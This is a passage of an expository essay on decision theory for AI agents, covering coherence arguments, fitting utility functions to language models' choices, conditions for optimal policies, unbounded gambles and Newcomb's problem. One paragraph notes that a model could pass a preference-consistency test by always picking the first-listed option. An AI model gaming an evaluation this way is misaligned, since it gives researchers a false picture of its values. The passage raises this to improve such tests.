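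One proposal is to put two histories in the same class if no optimising process, such as design or natural selection, is likely to favour one over the other. The utility function must then give every history in a class the same score.

Shah's example of an agent without a goal is a robot that just twitches. Nobody is likely to care about the exact sequence of twitches, so any class that contains the robot's sequence also contains others, and a utility function can no longer reward that sequence alone. But a function could still give 1 to the whole class of histories in which the robot does nothing useful, and the twitching robot would maximise that function. The traveller's loop can also still maximise a utility function, because some people like round trips.

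*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes that a maximiser need not be goal-directed, but argues that its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to model it as a maximiser. The trivial function is a poor model of the robot because you have to know the robot's next twitch before you can use the function to predict it.

Other defenders of utility theory accept that capable agents will have utilities over whole histories, but limit how complicated the function can be. An agent has to represent its goal, and a function that lists the right action for every possible past is usually far too long for any machine to store. The limit still allows the timeless book and an agent that follows rules. For example, a trading program might aim for profit but make no trade whenever the most profitable one is illegal. This is much easier to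 state as a preference about actions than as one about the distant future.

It is reasonable to expect simple goals, but this is an additional assumption, and it doesn't exclude useless behaviour. "Always take the option labelled A" is a very short goal, and an agent that has it will do nothing we would normally call pursuing an aim.

### Does inconsistency correct itself?

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle. She replies that an agent may have actual preferences inside it, and that these can conflict even if an observer could interpret its behaviour as coherent.

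In her example, Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a better membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something that seems no better than the $5 membership. An observer might suppose that it likes agreeing to things. If instead it wants its user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money that it wants its user to keep.

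Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit and talk. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

An agent might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or more consistent agents might outcompete it. Grace guesses that the resulting preferences will usually resemble the original ones. If a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop a desire for one intricate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

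This is a good answer to the claim that coherence can't affect behaviour, because pressure towards coherence makes some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. The strength of the effect is unknown. Grace notes that people still violate the independence axiom in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure also applies only when preferences really conflict. A creature that always trades fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change, though its owner may well have a reason to change it if he never wants to give more than thirteen.

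A more recent defence is that training that grades results will tend to eliminate agents that waste time and energy going in circles, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits their behaviour. This seems right, but it relies on a fact about training that doesn't follow from the theorems. Shah argued that we need a separate reason to think that an agent cares about results, and he agrees that there are such reasons. If training also grades how an agent gets its results, it may produce an agent that cares about that as well.

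### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also lose by trading, even if they contain no cycles. For example, the robot that judges plans by both u and −1/u can't compare the highway with the ferry. Suppose it has a ticket for a slightly better ferry, worth 8.1 instead of 8. It can't compare this with the highway either, so it might swap its ticket for a highway pass. It might then swap the pass for an ordinary ferry ticket, which is worse than its first ticket by both functions.

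The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can avoid such losses without filling the gaps. It only has to refuse any option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The robot gave up the better ferry ticket, so it now refuses the ordinary one and keeps the highway pass.

This policy always leaves the robot a permitted choice as long as it can keep what it has, because what it has is never worse than anything it gave up. The robot can also accept every improvement. If an option it once gave up were better than the improvement, then by transitivity that option would also be better than what the robot has now, which the policy rules out.

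Thornley disputes the claim that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximiser or risk pursuing dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several writers who make similar claims, and denies that any theorem supports them. Thornley and Shah agree that such a result holds for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. But they reject using the threat of exploitation to prove that preferences must be complete.

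The robot's choices now depend on its past. If it had started with the highway pass, it might have accepted the ordinary ferry ticket that it refuses here. If only the tickets count as outcomes, no utility function fits these choices, because the robot can't compare the highway with the ferry and isn't indifferent between them. In that case, the expected utility rule excludes an agent that wastes nothing. If whole histories count as outcomes, the trivial function fits this robot, as it fits any other.

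### Fitting a function to a language model's choices

A researcher who asks about a fixed list of outcomes can get answers that no utility function fits. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave large language models choices across a wide range of scenarios. They tested whether each model's stated preferences fit a consistent utility function and whether the models valued lotteries by expected utility. They report that more capable models appear to have increasingly coherent values.

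A good fit can be informative because random answers rarely form a ranking when there are many outcomes. The river robot's tree has seven final states, which make 21 pairs. A model that has to choose one state from each pair can answer in 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways, but only 7! = 5,040 of these are rankings. Random answers would therefore form a ranking about once in 416 attempts, or about once in 9.7 million with ten outcomes. A test with only three outcomes would be weak, because six of the eight possible sets of answers are rankings.

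Questions about lotteries make the test harder to pass. Suppose a model is indifferent between the ferry and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best final state and a 40% chance of the worst. It should then prefer the lottery if the chance of the best state rises to 70%, and the ferry if it falls to 50%. A utility function fitted to some of the model's answers therefore predicts others, and those predictions can be wrong.

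*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes another test, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. The model repeatedly chooses what to buy at given prices with a limited budget. Its choices are consistent with maximising a utility function exactly when they satisfy the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*. If the model chooses one bundle of goods when another would have cost less, the choice reveals a strict preference for the first, assuming that more is better. If the other would have cost the same, the choice reveals only that the model ranks the first at least as high. The axiom rules out any chain of these comparisons that returns to its start and includes a strict preference.

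Suppose a buyer has $10 each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each day she could have bought the other day's bundle for $8, so her choices reveal each bundle to be strictly better than the other. She also wasted $4, because buying each bundle on the opposite day would have got her the same fruit for $16 instead of $20.

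Her choices fail the test only because the observer treats an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as the same good. If the observer allows that she may want different fruit on different days, her choices are consistent.

*Revealed Rationality* aims to use such axioms in training, driving violations towards zero without choosing a utility function for the model. This could make a model consistent, but its beliefs and utility function might both still be terrible, so the paper treats other training signals as essential.

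Consistent answers also don't show by themselves whether a language model merely parrots opinions or has values that shape its decisions, a question Mazeika and colleagues raise. A model that copied the opinions of one consistent person would give answers that fit a utility function just as well. A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does when it can act.

A model could even pass without considering the outcomes. If every question lists its two options alphabetically, a model that always picks the first one produces a perfect ranking. Asking each question in both orders exposes this habit, but only if the researcher has already decided that the order makes no difference to the outcome. Otherwise "the ferry, listed first" could have utility 1 and "the ferry, listed second" utility 0, and the answers would fit a utility function again.

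## When does a highest-scoring branch exist?

The river robot always has a best plan because its finite tree contains only six complete plans. A best plan also exists for any problem with finitely many steps, actions and possible observations. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, add that expected utilities in such a problem are always finite, because each is an average over finitely many histories.

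Several plans may share the highest score. If the chance of a clear highway were exactly two thirds, the highway and the side road would both be worth 8, and the robot could take either. Ties further down the tree are also harmless. If the ferry were worth 7.5, the same as the bridge, the fork would be worth 7.5 whichever the robot planned to take, and backward induction carries only that value back to the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let an arbitrary rule choose among optimal policies. The robot could break ties by alphabetical order or a coin toss.

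A consistent way of breaking ties can matter if other people react to it. In the earlier bet on a coin under a cup, heads and tails tie at 5. But an opponent who places the coin and knows that the agent breaks ties alphabetically will place the coin tails up every time. The world model then has to include the opponent's reaction, and the two bets are no longer tied.

An infinite tree may have no highest-scoring plan because for every plan there is a better one, or it may contain plans that have no finite score.

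### Always better one step later

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example of the first problem. At each step, the agent can wait or act. If it first acts at step t, it earns 1 − 1/t, and it never earns anything else. It earns 0.5 if it first acts at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns 0.

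The scores get as close to 1 as we like but never reach it, so 1 is their *supremum*, the smallest number that no score exceeds. A maximum is a supremum that some policy reaches, so these scores have no maximum. Choosing the step at random doesn't reach 1 either, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

The philosopher John Pollock published a similar puzzle in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. Whatever day the owner picks, the next day would have been better, but never drinking it is worst of all.

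Backward induction can't start here because there is no last step. We can still write down the recursion for the value of not having acted before step t:

V(t) = max(1 − 1/t, V(t + 1))

V(t) = 1 for every t satisfies this equation, and so does V(t) = 5. In a finite tree, the utilities at the ends rule out false solutions such as 5. Even with the correct solution, 1, an agent that always takes the action with the higher value waits forever and earns 0, because at every step waiting leads to a state worth 1 and acting earns less.

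### Repair by discounting

Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so acting at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ × (1 − 1/t).

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted score | 0 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 |

The fourth step now has the highest score. Scores keep falling after that because the reward can grow by at most another quarter of a point, while the discount keeps shrinking it.

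For a discount factor γ, waiting from step t to step t + 1 is an improvement exactly when

γ × t/(t + 1) > (t − 1)/t

which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/t². With γ = 0.9 this is true at steps 1, 2 and 3 and false from step 4 on. With γ = 0.99 the two sides are equal at t = 10, so steps 10 and 11 tie for best. With γ = 0.999 the best step is 32. As γ approaches 1, the best step moves off without limit.

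Discounting gives the agent an answer, but the answer depends on a discount factor that wasn't in the original problem. This is reasonable if the factor describes something real. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a burglar takes the wine, its owner has a good reason to drink it in year 4. If the owner will certainly live forever and the wine is safe, discounting only hides the fact that no year is best.

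A fixed deadline also works. An agent that cares only about the first 100 steps should act at step 100 and earn 0.99. Lattimore and Hutter note that the designer then has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. (An agent that always looks just two steps ahead may postpone forever, because it keeps changing its plan.)

Discounting can fail if the rewards grow too quickly. If a wine gains one point a year, its score has no upper limit, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its discounted score is highest in years 9 and 10, which tie. If the wine instead improves by 20% a year, it gains more than the discount takes away, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so there is still no best year to drink it. Discounting also doesn't help an agent that can name any number below 1 and receive it at once, because the agent has infinitely many actions to choose from within a single step and none is best.

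### Why a best policy exists when the distant future fades

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when three conditions hold. The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. And whichever policy the agent follows, the expected total discounted reward after step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

The third condition always holds if the discount weights have a finite sum. For example, the weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, … add up to 9. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … have an infinite sum, so an agent that earns 1 point at every step has an infinite weighted total. With these weights, the theorem covers only environments where the expected rewards themselves shrink over time.

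To prove the theorem, take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Each begins with one of finitely many actions, so infinitely many share a first action. Keep only those. After that action, the agent can be in only finitely many situations, and there are finitely many ways to assign an action to each, so infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on the second step. Keep only those, and repeat this for every later step.

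The choices kept at each step make up a policy, π. For any number n, we can find policies in the original sequence that agree with π for the first n steps and have values as close as we like to the supremum. A set is *compact* if every sequence in it has a limit of this kind.

We still have to show that π reaches the supremum. Two policies that agree for n steps can differ only in the rewards they receive afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after step 100 count for less than 0.0003 in total, so π's value is within 0.0003 of the supremum. A large enough n makes the possible gap smaller than any given positive number, so the gap is zero. Because policies that agree for a long time have nearly equal values, the value is a *continuous* function of the policy, and a continuous function on a compact set always has a maximum.

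In the waiting example, the argument fails only at its last step. The policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and "act at step 1,000" agree with "wait forever" for longer and longer, so "wait forever" is their limit. Their values approach 1, but the value of the limit is 0. With discounting, their values approach 0 instead, so the value doesn't drop at the limit.

Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. They call a utility function continuous if, for every infinite history, knowing more and more of its first steps determines its utility more and more exactly. The waiting example fails this test. After a thousand steps of waiting, the utility could still turn out to be 0 or almost anything from 0.999 to 1, and a million more steps of waiting won't exclude the 0. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function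 has an optimal policy. (A *percept* is whatever the agent receives in one step, including any reward.)

Continuity is a stronger condition than the agent needs, because only sudden drops in utility can prevent a best policy from existing. Suppose that waiting forever earned 5 instead of 0. The utility would still be discontinuous, because it would jump upwards in the limit, but the best policy would be to wait forever.

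### Conditions from dynamic programming

David Blackwell proved in 1965 that if rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many actions, and the discount factor is below 1, then some optimal policy is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the present state.

*Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter, uses *contracting mappings* to prove this for finitely many states. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a day forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V is 10. If we start with a guess of 0 and apply the equation repeatedly, we get 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on up towards 10, while a guess of 20 leads to 19, 18.1 and so on down towards 10. Each round multiplies the error by 0.9. With many states and actions, each round shrinks the largest error at least as fast, so the recursion has only one bounded solution. The agent acts optimally by taking the best action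 according to that solution. In the undiscounted waiting example, nothing shrinks the error, which is why 1 and 5 could both be solutions.

With finitely many states and actions, the choice of discount factor also matters less. Another theorem of Blackwell's, cited in Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, shows that a single stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. So the best time to act can't keep getting later, as it does in the waiting example, where the reward depends on the date and every date is a different state. When the agent can't fully observe the state, Rosenberg and colleagues prove that a single policy is almost optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

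An optimal policy can still exist when rewards are unbounded, if they grow slowly. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, assumes a limit on how far the next expected reward can exceed the one the agent has just received. With finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy then exists. The wine that gains a point a year shows why such a limit helps, since even an agent that received the wine's full value every year would have a finite discounted total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 3 + … = 90.

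Researchers also sorted undiscounted problems by the signs of their rewards. In *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk lists the positive case, where no reward is below zero, and the negative case, where none is above zero. He adds a convergent case, where the absolute values of the rewards have a finite total under every policy. The waiting example is both positive and convergent, so these two conditions can ensure that every policy has a value but not that some policy has the highest one. Negative problems with finitely many actions do have an optimal policy. If an agent can only lose points, its total falls as the losses arrive, so a good result can't remain available after every finite wait and yet be lost by waiting forever.

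In 1977, David Kreps generalised all three cases to arbitrary utility functions on the whole sequence of states. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* allows countably many states and steps but only finitely many actions. It also generalises *conserving* strategies, which always take an action with the largest value in the recursion. Waiting forever is conserving because it gives up no value at any step, but an optimal strategy must also collect that value at some point.

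### Settling for nearly the best

When no policy is best, an agent can choose one whose value is within a small positive number ε of the supremum. If ε is 0.01, the waiting agent can act at any step from 100 onwards. Such a policy exists whenever the supremum is finite, because if no policy came that close, a smaller number would be the supremum.

The agent has to apply this tolerance to its whole plan, which means choosing a date and keeping to it. If it only checks that each action keeps it within 0.01 of the best available value, waiting passes the check at every step, and the agent again waits forever.

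The problem doesn't determine ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent may act at step 100 even though it knows that step 200 would score higher and that waiting carries no penalty. A smaller ε doesn't remove this objection. But an agent that rejects every policy because a better one exists gets nothing, so ε-optimal choice is clearly better.

If acting at step t earned t points, even this fallback would fail, because the supremum would be infinite and every policy would be infinitely far below it. Lattimore and Hutter accordingly warn that without their third condition, even ε-optimal policies may not exist.

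### Gambles without a finite average

The second problem can arise with a single choice. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, describe the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player gets $2ᵏ. The expected payment is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Few people would pay even $100 to play, though on this calculation they should pay any price.

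Daniel Bernoulli responded to this game in 1738 by averaging utility instead of money. If utility is the logarithm of the payment, the game has an expected utility of ln 4, the same as receiving $4 for certain. But if toss k pays e to the power 2ᵏ dollars, the logarithms of the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. Someone can design a game like this for any utility function without an upper limit.

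An infinite score, like an infinite penalty for injury, stays infinite when multiplied by any nonzero probability, so the agent can't prefer playing for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of playing. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

Liu and Koenig give an example in which an agent repeatedly tries to reach a goal, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The agent can use a method that loses 1 unit per attempt or one that loses 2, and a total loss of c units has utility −2ᶜ. With either method, the chance of needing n attempts is 1/2ⁿ. The first method then has utility −2ⁿ, so each n contributes −1 to the average. The second has utility −4ⁿ, so each n contributes −2ⁿ. Both averages are minus infinity, although the first method is better however many attempts the agent needs.

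Other sums never settle. Liu and Koenig mention rewards that alternate between +1 and −1, so the total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, is harder still. As Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), presents it, the prizes are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

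1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to ln 2, or about 0.69. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, they add up to about 1.04. If we take one positive term for every two negative ones, they add up to about 0.35. With a suitable order, we can get any total. The player will receive one prize, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

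An option with even a small chance of ending in a Pasadena game has no expected utility. If the river robot's highway has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in one, the highway has no expected utility, so the robot can't compare it with the side road. If both roads carry that chance, neither has an expected utility.

Wilkinson argues that this may be the situation of anyone who cares equally about all lives, adds up their value and is neutral about risk. His main argument uses a model of the far future in which life spreads to isolated clusters, such as distant galaxies. Each cluster may die out or found another, and the average life may be good or bad. If clusters reproduce at least as fast as they die, the total value of the future has no expected value. Wilkinson simplifies the model to a gamble he calls the Aquila game, in which the chance that the total exceeds a large number v shrinks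 only about as fast as 1/√v. He admits that the model is speculative, but giving it any probability above zero leaves every option without an expected value. He doesn't rely on the possibility that somebody will play a Pasadena game one day, because we may be entitled to give that probability zero.

### An agent that considers every program

An agent might face such gambles merely because it gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. De Blanc (2007) considers such an agent in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. The probabilities can shrink as hypotheses get more complicated, but they must stay above some positive computable function. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge exactly when that function is bounded.

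A short description can specify an enormous number. For example, a hypothesis could include a payoff with a utility of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. If describing this payoff takes 100 extra bits, the hypothesis may be about 10³⁰ times less likely than a similar one without the payoff. But the utility has ten billion zeros, so the hypothesis still dominates the probability-weighted average, and other hypotheses include even larger payoffs.

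The proof makes this exact. Number all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. No computable function f can stay at or above B forever. If one did, we could write a program that looks up its own number p and outputs f(p) + 1. That program is among the first p, so B(p) would be at least f(p) + 1, which contradicts the assumption. (If f falls below B only finitely many times, adding a constant to f gives the same contradiction.)

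Each program that outputs a number can be converted into a hypothesis in which everything the agent has seen so far happens as it did, and then an outcome follows whose utility is at least that number. This conversion is computable, so there is a computable lower bound on the hypotheses' probabilities. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the reciprocal of this bound, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

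de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the theorem to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. If its utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in this way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Gathering evidence doesn't help, because after any finite number of observations infinitely many of the troublesome hypotheses still fit.

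De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem. One is to let utility depend on something other than what the agent perceives, which he thinks would be more natural. The theorem would then no longer apply, but the averages might still diverge.

Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. His example is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's sequence of perceptions. This utility has no upper limit, but it can grow only about as fast as the length of the hypothesis's description. The hypothesis's probability shrinks much faster, so the average stays finite. Boundedness therefore isn't always necessary, though hardly anyone has a goal like this.

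The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. A finite list always gives a finite answer, but the answer may depend heavily on where the list ends. The St. Petersburg game is worth $40 if it ends without a prize after 40 tails, and $400 if it ends after 400. Leaving out hypotheses because their payoffs are too large also lets the agent's wishes determine its beliefs. De Blanc considers the remaining option, a bounded utility function, the simplest.

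### Testing the replies

If all utilities lie between two fixed numbers, so does the expected utility of every gamble, which therefore can't be infinite or undefined. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a separate argument for boundedness from Robert Aumann. If utilities had no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, but most people would refuse whatever the prize.

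A bounded utility function also has drawbacks. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which is always below 1. Saving a million lives has a utility of about 0.999. The agent would rather do that for certain than accept a 99.8% chance of saving a trillion, because the expected utility of that chance is below 0.998. It gives up the chance to save a million times as many lives to avoid a one-in-500 risk of failure. A higher bound only moves this behaviour to larger numbers, and the axioms don't determine where the bound should be.

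A bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The waiting example has none, even though its utilities all lie between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition solves both problems when the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, because a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. With finitely many percepts, de Blanc's unbounded utility functions can't be continuous. One such function gives t points for acting at step t and 0 for never acting.

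An agent that keeps unbounded utilities could instead use *dominance*. One option is better than another if it gives a higher chance of doing at least as well as any given outcome, whether or not the averages exist. By this rule, the agent correctly prefers a Pasadena game in which every prize is 1 point higher, and it prefers Liu and Koenig's cheap method. But often neither option dominates, even in ordinary choices. The river robot's highway has an average of 8.8 and the ferry gives a certain 8, but the highway may also end with a 4, so an agent limited to dominance can't choose between them.

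Several philosophers have tried to extend expected value to cover such gambles. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options at every percentile and averages the differences. By this measure, the improved Pasadena game is exactly 1 point better than the original. But the theory can't compare the Aquila game with a guaranteed payoff of 0, so Wilkinson rejects it as a guide to whether to reduce the risk of extinction. Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation is the number that the average payoff approaches, with probability close to 1, over a very long series of plays. The Pasadena game has one, but the Aquila game doesn't, because its average payoff stays as spread out as the payoff from a single play.

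Wilkinson prefers a theory that values an option by dropping the worst and best fraction ε of its possible results, averaging the rest, and letting ε shrink to zero. The Aquila game is symmetrical about 0, so its positive and negative results cancel and its value is 0. A further refinement, which compares two options percentile by percentile, lets the theory rank all of Wilkinson's test cases.

The refined theory has two features that should worry the designer of a planning agent. It violates independence, which backward induction relies on. Wilkinson replies that any theory covering these cases must violate independence or some other plausible condition. The theory also ranks any increase, however small, in the chance of an Aquila game that leans towards good outcomes above any certain finite gain, such as saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson acknowledges that this is surprising,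 and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value implies it.

Another option is to shrink extreme values with a curved utility function. For example, replacing each value in the Aquila game with its cube root gives the game an expected utility of 0. Wilkinson objects that this bases an agent's attitude to risk on which gambles cause trouble, when we should base it on simple cases where our judgements are clear. Also, if the utility function is unbounded, some more extreme gamble will still have no finite expected utility. For an agent that plans by backward induction, a bounded utility function seems the best of these choices, because it keeps independence and gives every gamble a finite expected utility.

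### Branches that stop early

A world model may also stop making predictions partway along a branch. This can happen in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises expected reward. Its hypotheses are programs that predict the next percept, and some run forever without producing another prediction. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1.

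Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to read the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, so the history ends there and needs its own utility. Or it could be ignorance, because something will happen next but the model doesn't specify what. Many probability distributions then fit the model, and a cautious agent can score each policy by how it does under the worst of them. This worst-case score can be computed with a *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that also works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

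Their "perilous" environment has two actions. Action 1 earns 1 point per step and is safe. Action 2 earns 2 points, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

If the agent always takes action 2, the reward at step t also has to be multiplied by the 1/2ᵗ chance of getting that far:

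2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

So if the missing probability means death, and death earns nothing, the agent should play safe.

The ignorance reading reverses this choice. In this environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst case after the predictions stop is 1 point per step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which is more than 1. If 0 were also on the list of possible rewards, even though the environment never predicts it, the worst case would be 0 points per step and the value would fall back to 2/3.

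A third approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction, ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. This removes the danger in the perilous environment.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 from then on | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
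| Ignored, with the rest scaled up | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. They also don't think ignorance alone justifies expecting the worst. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival, so interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death requires evidence about the particular world model.

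The zero point of the reward scale also matters under the death reading. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves death at 0 and so makes death relatively better. In the perilous environment, subtracting more than half a point from both rewards is enough to make the agent prefer action 2. If the rewards are −1 for the safe action and −2 for the dangerous one, always playing safe is worth −1 and always taking the dangerous action is worth −2/3. The agent then chooses the dangerous action despite its lower reward at every step, because it ends the losses sooner. To avoid causing this by accident, the designer has to decide what utility an early end should have, just as for any other outcome.

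## What does it mean for an action to lead to an outcome?

To score an action, an agent needs P(o | a), the probability of each outcome given that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of reasoning that ignores how these probabilities depend on the action. A student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

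One event can change the probability of another without causing it. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, because the first toss is evidence about the coin. An action can be evidence in the same way. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the action, so it takes into account everything the action is evidence for. Under *causal decision theory*, it takes into account only what the action causes.

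The river robot chooses the same road under both theories. The highway is clear with probability 0.8 for reasons unrelated to the robot, so the robot's choice gives it no evidence about the traffic.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of a case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. For simplicity, utility here equals dollars.

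An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the predictor has left and nothing it does now can change the contents. If p is its probability that the opaque box is full, then

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

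Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for every value of p, so it takes both.

With these amounts, the evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) therefore argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems of this kind are fairly common. Employers predict whether their staff will be trustworthy, and someone with access to an AI system's source code may predict its behaviour far more accurately. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

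The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The opaque box was usually full for people who took it alone and empty for people who took both, so someone who took both and got only $1,000 would have got nothing by taking the opaque box alone. Some add that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should develop a disposition to take one box, because that disposition causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. They still consider taking one box irrational once the predictor has left.

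In Newcomb's problem, an agent's designer writes its program before the predictor examines it, so even a causal decision theorist has reason to write a program that takes one box.

### Intervening in a causal model

Everitt and his co-authors express the difference with three variables: a hidden state s, the action a and the outcome o. The hidden state influences both the action and the outcome, and the action also influences the outcome. The probability of all three together is

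P(s, a, o) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(o | s, a)

The two theories then use different probabilities for the outcome:

evidential: P(o | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(o | s, a)

causal: P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(o | s, a)

Unlike the causal agent, the evidential agent updates its belief about the hidden state on its own action. An *intervention*, written *do(a)*, sets the action directly and deletes the factor P(a | s), which represents the usual influences on the action. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines an intervention in a causal model made of equations as replacing one variable's equation with a constant. The agent then recalculates only what depends on that variable.

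In Newcomb's problem, let the hidden state be the contents of the opaque box. If the agent initially thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5. Conditioning on taking one box raises this probability to 0.99, and conditioning on taking both lowers it to 0.01. Intervening on the action leaves it at 0.5, so under intervention, taking one box has an expected value of 500,000 and taking both has an expected value of 501,000.

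Intervention looks more sensible in another example. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also fond of cats, and someone offers the agent a kitten to pet. Petting it is pleasant and harmless, but people who have the parasite are more likely to do it. An evidential agent refuses, because petting the kitten would be evidence that the agent has the parasite. A causal agent pets the kitten, because refusing has no effect on whether the agent is infected.

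Evidential theorists answer this with the *tickle defence*. The agent can already feel whether it is drawn to the kitten, and once it knows that, petting the kitten gives it no further evidence about the parasite. The defence requires the agent to know its own desires, and some agents may not.

In other cases, self-knowledge doesn't help. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying implies that there are no termites and refusing implies that there are.

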